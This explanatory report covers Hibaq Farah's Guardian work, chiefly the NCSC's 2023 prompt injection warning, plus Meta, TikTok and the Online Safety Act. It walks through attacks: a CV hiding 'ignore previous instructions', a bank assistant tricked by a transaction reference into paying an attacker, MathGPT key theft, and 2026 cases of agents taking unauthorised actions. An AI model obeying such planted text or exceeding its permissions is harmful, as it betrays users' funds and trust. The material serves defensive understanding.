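# Hibaq Farah's Guardian reporting on AI, online safety and UK AI policy

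## Hibaq Farah's work at the Guardian and its setting

The Guardian, a British newspaper, appointed Hibaq Farah as a UK technology reporter around the time artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots came into wide use. The articles that outside evidence links to Farah cover a government warning about chatbot security and the conduct of two social media companies, Meta and TikTok. At least one dates from August 2023, about two months before the UK's Online Safety Act became law and the government held the first AI Safety Summit.

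Most of what is on record about Farah's career comes from *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*, a short appointment notice on Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism. Farah joined the Guardian as an editorial intern in July 2019, later moved to a full-time staff job, and worked as a journalist and reporter before becoming its UK technology reporter. The new beat covered AI, big tech, social media platforms and the internet in general. Farah holds degrees from SOAS University of London and City University of London.

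The notice is undated. Its invitation to congratulate Farah on Twitter suggests it may date from before the platform became X in July 2023, though many publications kept using the old name. An appointment in the first half of 2023 would fit the August articles, but that is a guess. The notice also gives little detail about the years between the internship and the technology post, listing job titles but no articles. How long Farah covered technology, and what came next, is unconfirmed.

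### The traced articles

Three articles carry Farah's name in some outside source, and the evidence is firmer for two of them than for the third. The firmer pair appears on the Benton Institute's page *Hibaq Farah*, an author page kept by an American non-profit that follows communications policy. In rough order of date, the three are:

- August 2023 or soon after: "How is Meta's news ban affecting communications amid Canada wildfires?" Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had begun blocking news on its platforms in Canada during the country's worst wildfire season, and the article asked what this did to the flow of information. The Benton Institute lists it under Farah's name without a publication date; the month comes from the events in the summary.
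- 30 August 2023: "UK cybersecurity agency warns of chatbot 'prompt injection' attacks". The article relayed a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, about text that makes a chatbot depart from its developer's instructions. Farah's byline, the line that names an article's author, appears in a search listing. Goldstein Report's *UK cybersecurity agency warns of chatbot 'prompt injection' attacks* links to the article, and the link supplies the date, but it names no author.
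- Date unknown: "TikTok staff told to avoid flagging problems with Amazon accounts". Some TikTok moderators had instructions not to act against more than 60 Amazon-related accounts, because Amazon advertised heavily on the platform. The Benton Institute lists this one under Farah's name as well. Its summary puts the instructions "in the autumn", so the article probably came out in the following winter or later.

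Benton lists no co-authors for its two entries, but that doesn't establish that Farah wrote them alone. The list must be far from complete, since a staff reporter on a daily paper writes many more than three articles a year. Further titles are most likely to turn up in the reference lists of academic papers, in parliamentary briefings and on the websites of organisations that Farah quoted.

A search listing is weak evidence for a byline, as the Guardian learned after ChatGPT came out. A researcher found what looked like a Guardian article from a few years earlier. According to MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*, the Guardian searched at length, asked the named reporter, and concluded that ChatGPT had made the article up. Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, wrote that the invention was fluent enough to seem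 believable even to the reporter, who had never written it. Confusion over authorship has continued since. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of fake authors and AI-generated articles, last updated in September 2026, which also records real writers who used AI against their editors' rules.

None of this casts doubt on whether the prompt injection article exists. Goldstein Report points to its address on the Guardian's site, and other outlets covered the same NCSC warning on the same day. The attribution to Farah is probably right, since search listings tend to take author names from the publisher's own page data, but a listing is not an independent source for who wrote the article.

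This account is based on outside summaries of the three articles and on the documents and events behind them, not on the Guardian's own text. The summaries don't establish Farah's exact wording. In Goldstein Report's version of the opening, hackers can use chatbots to cause "scary real-world consequences", but "scary" could be Farah's word, an editor's or the agency's. The summaries also don't show whom else Farah contacted for comment, whether the articles included a critic of the NCSC's view, or how much space the companies had to reply. They don't show where the Guardian placed the stories on its site either, which greatly affects how many people read them. The headlines don't help with any of these questions, because at most newspapers an editor writes them.

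### News reports and columns

Readers can infer different things about Farah from these articles depending on whether they are news reports or columns. In a news report, the journalist tells readers what happened and what named people said about it, while a columnist argues for their own view. The Guardian publishes both. Amnesty International UK's page *Nesrine Malik* describes Malik as a columnist and long read writer for the paper, whereas Talking Biz News gives Farah the job titles of a reporter.

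Two pieces about the AI Safety Summit show the contrast between news and opinion. Perrigo (2023), *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, covered the event as news for TIME, which labels the article "opinion: false" in its page data. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, reflects on the two-day summit. It calls the event a "jamboree" and argues that it moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". Because that argument is an opinion, quotations of it need attribution.

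News and opinion are less separate than the labels suggest. In the headline of one of its news reports, TIME said the summit ended with "Limited, but Meaningful, Progress", which is a judgment of sorts. Reporters also decide which story to pursue and which quotation goes first. Still, the distinction makes clear who is responsible for a claim. The warning in the prompt injection article that attackers can manipulate chatbots comes from the NCSC, and it would be a mistake to cite it as Farah's opinion of AI.

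Unlike the other articles, the TikTok article relied on internal communications the Guardian had seen, so the paper was vouching for a factual claim itself rather than relaying a public statement. That takes more reporting and carries more risk of error. The claim is still about what TikTok's staff were told, and the article doesn't argue for what the law should do. None of the three traced articles appears to be a column, and Farah's own views on AI and its regulation are not on record here.

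### Language models and chatbots

These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained to predict what comes next in a text. *ChatGPT and large language models*, published on 14 March 2023 by David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the NCSC, explains how developers train them. Developers collect a huge body of text, typically scraped from the open internet and sometimes including books, scientific research or social media posts. There is too much text for anyone to filter out everything false or offensive. A training algorithm then analyses how the words relate to one another and turns those relations into a probability model.

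A person gives the model a prompt, such as a question. The software breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The summit took place at Bletchley", the token "Park" would get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole reply.

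A chatbot is a program that answers users in conversation. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022. It lets people put questions to a language model in ordinary language. David C and Paul J described it as based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and pointed out that the underlying technology was even older. For the public, ChatGPT was new mainly in how easy it was to use.

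The models of early 2023 were typically static once trained. Developers could adjust one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data, and users could supply new material, up to whole documents, by pasting it into the prompt. Pasting is easy and useful, but it creates a security risk. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the pasted document as a single sequence of tokens, so it can treat a sentence planted in the document as a command. This is called prompt injection, and the NCSC has since warned that it may never be fully fixed, as The Record reported in *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

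Prediction also explains the fake Guardian article. A model that has processed many newspaper references can produce a new one with a plausible headline and a real reporter's name, because those are likely tokens in that position. Nothing in the prediction procedure checks whether the article exists. Such inventions are usually called "hallucinations", and David C and Paul J count them among the technology's serious flaws, along with bias and a tendency to go along with leading questions.

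### The UK in mid-2023

By the spring of 2023 ChatGPT was, in the NCSC authors' words, "one of the fastest growing consumer applications ever", and competitors were rushing to release their own products. Many offices were using it before they had rules for it. Inquirer Technology's *British officials say AI chatbots could carry cyber risks* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll that found many corporate employees used such tools to draft emails, summarise documents and do preliminary research. About 10% said their bosses had explicitly banned external AI tools, and a quarter did not know whether their company allowed them.

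The NCSC's March post addressed this situation, and much of its advice concerned what people typed. David C and Paul J explained that models did not then automatically absorb one user's query and repeat it to another, which was a common fear. But the company that ran the service could see the query, stored it, and would almost certainly use it at some point to develop the product. Hackers might also get at the stored queries, or the company might change hands. The post added that a question can be sensitive because of who asks it, and gave the example of a chief executive who asks how best to lay off an employee. It advised people to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots and to submit nothing that would cause trouble if it became public.

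The post was fairly calm about crime. It predicted more convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, including emails in languages the attacker did not speak. It also said that criminals already inside a network might ask a chatbot what to do next, much as they would use a search engine. It rated the risk of an unskilled attacker producing highly capable malicious software as low, because the models of the day did better at simple tasks than complex ones and only an expert could spot their mistakes. The post predicted that this would change as models improved, so its rating describes the risk in early 2023.

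The agency returned to the subject on 30 August with the two posts on which the Guardian article was based. By then the concern had shifted from what employees typed into chatbots to what companies were building with them. BusinessLIVE's *British officials warn about danger posed by AI chatbots* (2023) reported that some people expected chatbots to displace internet searches, customer service work and sales calls, and that the NCSC saw particular risk in connecting models to an organisation's other business processes. In a passage that Goldstein Report reproduces, the NCSC told companies that a startup selling such a service might no longer exist in two years, and that a provider could change the model a product relied on without any action by the product's developer. The agency described the general understanding of these systems as still "in beta", the software term for a product in testing.

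Parliament, meanwhile, was close to finishing the Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023. The Act places safety duties on certain internet services. Its stated purpose, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), is that services should be safe by design and give children a higher standard of protection than adults. Ministers were also preparing the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. An article in PoliticsHome beforehand argued that there was as yet "no shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI" and that the summit could begin to supply one. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

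## The August 2023 report on prompt injection in chatbots

The warning in the Guardian's article of 30 August 2023 came from two posts that the NCSC published on its website that day. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, addressed organisations building products on large language models (LLMs). David C had also co-written the March post on ChatGPT. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, by Martin R, a data science researcher at the agency, covered machine learning more widely and described specific attacks.

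According to a summary, the Guardian article's opening included the phrase "scary real-world consequences". The wording almost certainly came from the agency and not from Farah or an editor, because Martin R wrote of prompt injection in the posts that "the real-world consequences could be scary too".

The security company Tenable's blog, *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, lists the Guardian article by title among four news reports on the warning but doesn't name its author, so the search listing is still the only evidence for Farah's byline. No outside evidence links Farah to any other article on chatbots or generative AI.

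### The attacks the NCSC described

Martin R defined prompt injection as a user creating an input designed to make the model behave in an unintended way. This could produce offensive content, leak confidential information, or cause trouble in another system that accepts the model's output without checking it. By then, people had published hundreds of examples, some little more than jokes. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot generated text questioning its own existence.

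The most serious real case in the posts involved MathGPT, a model that turned questions in ordinary language into computer code for mathematical operations. A security researcher found that the system ran text from users as code, and used this to get into the computer that hosted the model. The researcher extracted an API key, a secret string that gives software access to an online service, and then disclosed the attack. This was a demonstration and not a crime, but it showed that the damage depended on what the surrounding software did with the text. If MathGPT had only displayed its answers, the same input would have produced odd answers but no access to the computer.

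David C's real example was milder. A hostile user got an organisation's chatbot to make upsetting or embarrassing statements, which quickly appeared on social media. David C considered this only a small risk to the organisation's reputation.

### Why outside text can act as a command

David C explained the weakness by citing research suggesting that an LLM "inherently cannot distinguish between an instruction and data". More than two years later, David C explained it more fully in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, using the example of a tool for recruiters. The developer writes an instruction for the model to score whether a CV meets the job requirements. The software then joins each candidate's CV to that instruction and sends both to the model as one prompt. If a candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the application,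 the model may follow it.

The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the hidden line. Developers can label the CV as data and train a model to give more weight to the developer's instructions than to anything inside the labels. Both measures make the wrong response less likely, but they don't rule it out, because the labels are also text in the same sequence.

Security specialists call the CV attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and only writes something that the system later processes. Martin R's 2023 definition, in which a user creates the input, fits direct prompt injection better. A direct attacker has to be in the conversation, whereas an indirect attack can reach an innocent person's chatbot through an email, a web page or a payment.

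### The bank assistant

The 2023 posts included an indirect attack, the example that most of the press picked up. David C described a hypothetical bank whose LLM assistant answers account holders' questions about their finances and also takes instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with a prompt injection hidden in the transaction reference, the short text that accompanies a payment. When the customer later asks the assistant, "am I spending more this month?", it analyses their transactions, including the malicious one. The hidden text then causes it to send the customer's money to the attacker's account.

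The case is a thought experiment, which David C introduced as something "easy to imagine" without naming a bank, writing out the hidden text or estimating how often such an attack would work. The December 2025 post does not cite a real theft of this kind either.

The example is well chosen because the customer does nothing careless. The theft depends on the bank's assistant being able to both read text that strangers can write and move money. An assistant that could only read the account might give the customer a false answer, but it could not pay anyone. A bank that wants its assistant to make payments could require the customer to confirm each one outside the chat.

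### How other outlets covered the warning

The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* put the weakness in its headline and quoted the bank example at length. Its quotation differs from the NCSC's present text and omits the customer's question about spending, which the Washington Times (2023) included when it quoted the passage a day later. The NCSC may have revised the wording around the time of publication. Some reporters evidently saw the posts early, since the Reuters story, as carried by the Lincoln Daily News (2023), described them as "due to be published".

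That Reuters story, by Raphael Satter, probably reached the most readers, because other outlets reprinted it. In the version on Global News, a bank's chatbot might make an unauthorised transaction "if a hacker structured their query just right". This wording has the hacker talking to the chatbot, so a reader could conclude that a bank need only check who has logged in. In David C's version, the genuine customer asks the question, so a login check would not help. Reuters did add an outside comment from Oseloka Obiora of the cybersecurity firm RiverSafe, who predicted "disastrous consequences" if businesses adopted AI without the necessary checks.

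Shorter accounts lost more detail. Joshi (2023), in *Prompt injection attacks threaten AI chatbots, and other cybersecurity news to know*, a monthly round-up for the World Economic Forum, kept Martin R's definition and the forecast that the risk would grow, but dropped the bank example. Vumetric (2023), in *UK's NCSC Warns Against Cybersecurity Attacks on AI*, wrote that prompt injection works "the same way as SQL injection attacks", a much older way of breaking into databases. David C had mentioned SQL injection only as a classical attack that specialists know how to solve, and had added that testing products built on LLMs might need different techniques, closer to the social engineering that fraudsters use on people.

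Which of these versions the Guardian's article most resembled is unknown.

### The advice to developers

In their posts, Martin R wrote that no failsafe measure would remove the risk, and David C wrote that some strategies made attacks harder but none was "surefire". Most of their advice was therefore about the system around the model.

David C told organisations to design the system so that they would be happy with the worst the model could do with its permissions. A bank, for example, would have to assume that an attacker could at some point control the assistant, and work out what that attacker could reach. Martin R suggested putting a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions even if the model was prompted to take them. The bank's rule might block any payment to a new account. Because the rule is ordinary software, persuasive wording in a transaction reference would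 not affect it.

At least one company, Honeycomb, which makes tools for debugging software, was already working this way. It had seen people attempt prompt injection against its product, in some cases to extract customer information. The Record reported that the company kept its LLM away from user data and the systems behind the product. The Washington Times quoted Honeycomb's Phillip Carter as writing that it did not want "a rogue agent running in our infrastructure".

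Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* explained why such precautions mattered more than they had a few months earlier. The possible damage depends on how much power the model has over outside systems, and a standalone chatbot poses a fairly low risk. An attacker who gets one to misbehave obtains text, perhaps embarrassing or confidential. Once a company lets the model send emails, delete records or make payments, an attacker who controls its output can do the same without breaking into the company's network. David C wrote that by the summer of 2023, organisations in all sectors were looking at building LLMs into their services.

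Martin R's post also covered problems that have better remedies. In December 2022, attackers uploaded malicious files to a public code library under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a machine learning framework. Many users installed the malicious version because their software normally gave the public library precedence. Checking where software comes from prevents much of this. Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material used to train a model, is harder to stop. The Record noted recent research showing that an attacker could poison even extremely large models with access to a very small part of their training data.

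### The December 2025 post

In a written parliamentary question in October 2024, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces online, Lord Clement-Jones asked how ministers had assessed the risk of prompt injection to government systems that process outside material, and whether they had detected any attacks. Lord Vallance replied that the government had assessed the risk as part of its framework for generative AI and kept it under review, but he did not say whether any attacks had occurred.

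David C's second post, of 8 December 2025, addressed the comparison that Vumetric had repeated in 2023. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and inserts the visitor's text directly into a command that looks up that customer. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, and may be able to copy or change everything stored there. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as something to look up, whatever it contains.

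In both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker supplies data that a system carries out as an instruction. David C called the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data separately. An LLM makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token, so David C argued that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way.

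The post proposed a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C described LLMs as "inherently confusable" and advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. An LLM may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

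David C was sceptical of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. He also warned buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Monitoring is more promising, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, and a run of failed actions may reveal the attack early.

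The post also described a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the bank example, the assistant would lose its power to make payments as soon as it read a reference written by a stranger. This would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent many of the tasks that make an assistant useful. The Record reported that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

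Compared with this, the 2023 warning holds up well on the main point. David C wrote then that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology", when it would have been easy to treat it as a passing bug. The reference to software "in beta" was less helpful, because developers normally fix a beta product's faults before its full release. A company could have read the advice as a reason to wait a year or two and then connect the model to its payment system. The 2025 post rules out that reading.

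David C also expects that a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection may follow if companies build generative AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected themselves, and the breaches of that period hit Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, among others. The cases The Record listed in December 2025 were smaller. Attackers had uncovered the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and stolen secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, while the CV trick was still partly theoretical.

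### Agents and the position in 2026

The NCSC has since turned its attention to agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. In May 2026 it joined agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States in publishing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the guidance, agents have the same weaknesses as the LLMs inside them. For instance, an attacker might put a malicious prompt in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware.

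One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the bank example, but is set in a large organisation. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to handle purchasing. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. Other agents rely on the purchasing agent's output, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

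The 2023 posts understated this side of the problem. In David C's example, one customer loses money and would presumably notice. The posts did not cover agents that pass instructions to one another, or the difficulty of working out afterwards which agent went wrong. The omission was reasonable in August 2023, when companies were mostly still adding chatbots to existing products. Martin R did predict that the risk would grow as LLMs passed more data to other services.

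The agencies' main recommendation is stricter than anything in the 2023 posts. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. But the agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations have evidently gone further than the agencies would like. In its own summary, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to begin with small pilots and not to deploy any agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain.

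The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk uses, it recommended running agents in isolated environments, blocking network connections by default where possible, and keeping a way to stop an agent immediately. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, and the measures apply just as well to an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. They amount to a more detailed version of the worst-case design that David C recommended in 2023. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace them.

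AI companies have come closer to the agency's view. CyberScoop reported that they increasingly acknowledge that these weaknesses are enduring, though they say they are working on solutions. One approach is to train models on examples of attacks, and the May guidance recommends a form of this. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported in November on research in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, which suggests that developers need varied examples more than numerous ones.

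## Reports on Meta and TikTok, and the Online Safety Act

The two platform stories that the Benton Institute lists under Farah's name concern Meta's news block in Canada and TikTok's list of Amazon accounts that moderators were to leave alone. Together, they show how a platform's commercial interests can determine what users see and what moderators remove, though there is no record of Farah drawing this conclusion.

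### Meta's news block in Canada

Canada's Online News Act requires technology companies to pay publishers for linking to their articles or reusing them. Meta called the law "unworkable", according to The Hustle's *Meta vs. Canada is a long pattern of dismantling news*, and removed news from its Canadian platforms. In June 2023 it tested blocking news links for a small number of users, and on 1 August it announced that the block would cover everyone. Columbia Journalism Review's *As wildfires rage in Canada, Meta's news block bites* (2023) reported that people who tried to post a link saw the message "In response to Canadian government legislation, news content can't be shared."

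Within weeks, wildfires had driven thousands of people from their homes. Some residents said it was "insanely difficult" to find verifiable information, according to *Meta accused of endangering lives over Canada news block as wildfires rage*, an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post. Some people posted screenshots of articles to get round the block, while others asked Meta to lift it, at least temporarily. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused the company of "putting corporate profits ahead of people's safety", The Hustle reported. Pascale St-Onge, a Canadian MP, called the ban "irresponsible" and said that Meta had not taken part in the regulatory process, according to Verdict.

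Meta blamed the law. It had a point, because Canada had put a price on news links and a company can decline to pay. But GZERO Media's *Meta's news ban in Canada has led to a media disaster* reported a year later that Google, which faced the same law, had eventually reached a deal with media outlets. Google had more reason to compromise, since a search engine needs news links more than a social network does.

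The evidence of harm from August 2023 is mainly residents' testimony, which supports claims of frustration and delay better than claims of injury. Later research suggests that many people did not go elsewhere for their news. Parker, Park and colleagues, in *When Journalism is Turned Off*, found that six months after the ban, about 33% of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram for Canadian politics and current affairs. Edwards (2025), in *Meta news ban could prove detrimental during wildfires, experts say*, described a resident of The Pas, a town in northern Manitoba, who kept refreshing Facebook during that year's fires and found alarming photos of flames and smoke. Nearly two years after the block began, Facebook was still a "lifeline" for people like her.

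The Benton summary of Farah's article doesn't include a reply from Meta.

### TikTok's instructions on Amazon accounts

The TikTok story relied on messages from Lark, the company's internal messaging system. According to DesignRush, a team lead who managed moderators told them not to tag or remove content from the listed Amazon accounts. A site lead, a senior employee responsible for the whole site, was in the chat. The Washington Examiner's *TikTok staffers told not to flag Amazon accounts for questionable content* reported that the chat group existed to pass on policy updates and included dozens of moderators, team leaders and site managers. The list included Amazon Prime Video, Amazon Music, Twitch and Audible. The instruction seems to have followed a "wrong decision" by moderators about Amazon, and apparently nobody withdrew the instruction.

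A TikTok spokesperson called the allegations about its policies "wrong or based on misunderstandings", said the Guardian had not supplied enough information for the company to investigate its other claims, and said TikTok's guidelines apply equally to all content. The Washington Examiner noted that the published guidelines do not mention an exemption for commercial partners. This is a weak rebuttal, since moderators act on what their managers tell them, and this message came through the channel for policy changes.

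Some retellings claim more than the evidence supports. The Washington Examiner wrote that TikTok had told employees not to remove "questionable posts made by Amazon", whereas the Benton summary refers only to "potential problems". Neither describes a particular post that broke the rules and stayed up. The messages also don't show that TikTok's senior leadership chose this policy or that moderators at other sites followed it.

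The Washington Examiner's article is undated, but it links to a story about "unprecedented" war crimes charges, which matches a case that American prosecutors announced in December 2023. So Farah's article probably dates from about that month. The other two accounts credit the Guardian without naming a reporter, so they don't show whether Farah had a co-author.

Meta announced its block, so ministers and residents could object. TikTok's users, however, had no way to notice that moderators were ignoring certain accounts, and the public found out only because the Guardian saw the messages. Outsiders can scrutinise a hidden decision like this only if someone leaks it or a regulator can demand information.

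### How the Online Safety Act works

No article by Farah on the Online Safety Bill is confirmed. The resulting Act is the main UK law on how platforms handle harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027, more than three years after the bill became law.

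The Act covers two main kinds of service with links to the UK. User-to-user services let people post or share content that other users can encounter, and include social networks, forums and dating apps. Search services let people search more than one website or database. Separate rules cover services that publish pornography. The Act exempts some services, as the law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) explains, including those whose only user-generated content is email or text messages and those where people can only comment on the provider's own material.

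All user-to-user and search services must reduce the risk of people using them for illegal activity and have systems for removing illegal content. They have stronger, proactive duties for "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and some drugs and weapons offences. These duties took effect in March 2025.

Under the children's duties, a service that children are likely to use must also keep them away from some legal material, such as content that promotes eating disorders, encourages serious violence or bullies people. Since the end of July 2025, pornography sites have had to use "highly effective" age checks.

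Ofcom publishes codes of practice with measures that companies can adopt to meet their duties. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from a site or block access to it. According to Woodhouse, some critics see the Act as a threat to free expression, privacy and data security, while others think it protects children too weakly and deals poorly with AI.

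Early results for children are disappointing. At a House of Lords hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Nine months is a short time to judge a law of this size, and Ofcom is still adding to its rules. It announced stronger measures later in November in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

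The Act's duties on illegal content and child safety would probably have made little difference to either of Farah's stories. Those duties cover harmful material on platforms, whereas Canadians were complaining that Meta had blocked useful material. The Act separately protects journalistic content on the largest platforms, but nobody has tested those protections against a blanket block like Meta's. An instruction to ignore certain accounts could now put TikTok in breach if one of them posted illegal content, because advertisers get no exemption. An ordinary violation of TikTok's own guidelines would not trigger the illegal content and child safety duties.

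### How far the Act reaches chatbots

The government published the draft Online Safety Bill in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and wrote its definitions with social networks and search engines in mind. Ofcom explained how those definitions apply to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter followed the death of a teenager in the United States who had grown attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of another chatbot platform had also created bots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British children who had died.

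Suppose a chatbot encourages someone to take their own life, which is a crime when a person does it intentionally. Whether the Act covers the reply depends on how the service works:

- If another user built the bot and shared it on the platform, the reply is user-generated content, and the platform has the same duties as for a human's post.
- If the person copies the reply onto a social network, that network must treat it like any other post, wherever the text came from.
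- If the bot draws on live results from several websites, it is a search service and has the duties of one.
- If the company built the bot itself, and it answers one person at a time from its model alone, the Act probably doesn't apply.

Ofcom explained the last case in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: it lets people interact only with the bot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The person in the example reads the same words each time, so the distinction makes little sense as a way of protecting people. It exists because Parliament designed the law for content passing between users.

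Winston Taylor's analysis covers harder cases under the Act. A social network has to act on user-generated content, but that doesn't include the output of a chatbot the network runs itself. A bot that Meta operates on Instagram could therefore be regulated less strictly than one made by an Instagram user. Replika, which offers an AI companion for one person, resembles a single-player game and probably falls outside the Act. The Act probably does cover Girlfriend GPT's platform, because people can share the characters they create there. ChatGPT's search function may make it a search service, but lawyers still have to settle whether such a product controls the search engine behind it or uses someone else's.

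Even on a service the Act covers, it is unclear when a chatbot's words are illegal. Many offences depend on what the offender intended or knew, and the Act does not specify whether a chatbot can meet that test or whether its provider's or user's state of mind counts instead. A company could therefore argue that a reply is not illegal content and that it has no duty to remove it.

Ofcom was slow to clear this up. In April 2025 a charity complained that the regulator had "repeatedly declined to state" whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties, according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025). The complaint was a little unfair, since the open letter had already covered many chatbots, but it was reasonable for one-to-one chatbots. According to MLex, Ofcom later acknowledged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, and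 Ofcom official Mark Bunting described its approach as "case by case".

### Enforcement and amendments in 2025 and 2026

By early 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including some against an AI "nudification" site, which produces fake nude images, for lacking robust age checks. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, Ofcom then opened cases on X, over its Grok chatbot, and on Novi, over its Joi.com service.

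The Grok case followed a public outcry over people using the chatbot to make sexualised edits of images. The law firm JMW explained in *Non-consensual intimate images* that Ofcom could investigate X, the social network, but not xAI, which provides Grok. The Act therefore covered sharing the images better than making them. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation in October.

On 16 February 2026 the UK government promised to close the "legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties. Two weeks later, ministers proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) conceded that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The amendment would let ministers write new rules later, which Hanson and Levitt said would allow full consultation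 on new risks.

The House of Lords wanted faster action and voted in March for a new criminal offence covering unsafe chatbots, with up to five years in prison (Figueiredo, 2026, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*). The government instead offered to report on its progress by the end of the year. Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights group 5Rights, called this "process not action" in a debate on 16 April (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). She argued that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children. Lord Hanson replied that he shared the aim of protecting children.

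The government's version became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit priority offences. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that content is only a small share of its material. New regulations could give chatbot providers the same illegal content duties as social networks and extend Ofcom's fines to them. They could also change the Online Safety Act's wording on bots, which might settle the question of intent.

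The power itself places no duties on a chatbot company. Ministers must publish draft regulations or a progress report by 31 December 2026. In June the online safety minister confirmed in a written parliamentary answer, *Internet* (Narayan, 2026), that the government was using the power to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal content duties.

Kidron's criticism is persuasive because the power covers only illegal content and crime. Even after ministers used the power, a one-to-one chatbot that gave a child legal but harmful advice about dieting could remain outside the children's duties. This gap matters more as chatbots spread. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, found that a smaller share of adults, two thirds, used chatbots and that both groups turned to them for companionship.

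Other changes in April were more direct. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the Crime and Policing Act requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. It also makes it an offence for companies as well as individuals to make or supply nudification tools and generators of child abuse images. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed the same day, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services or features. The consultation on how to use that power included age and time limits for chatbots, so the power could cover some of the legal but harmful material that section 248 leaves out.

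Ministers have since decided to ban social media for under-16s. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says they plan to follow Australia's model, which covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They intend to present the first regulations to Parliament before the end of 2026 and bring the changes into effect in spring 2027.

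## UK AI regulation and the Bletchley Park summit

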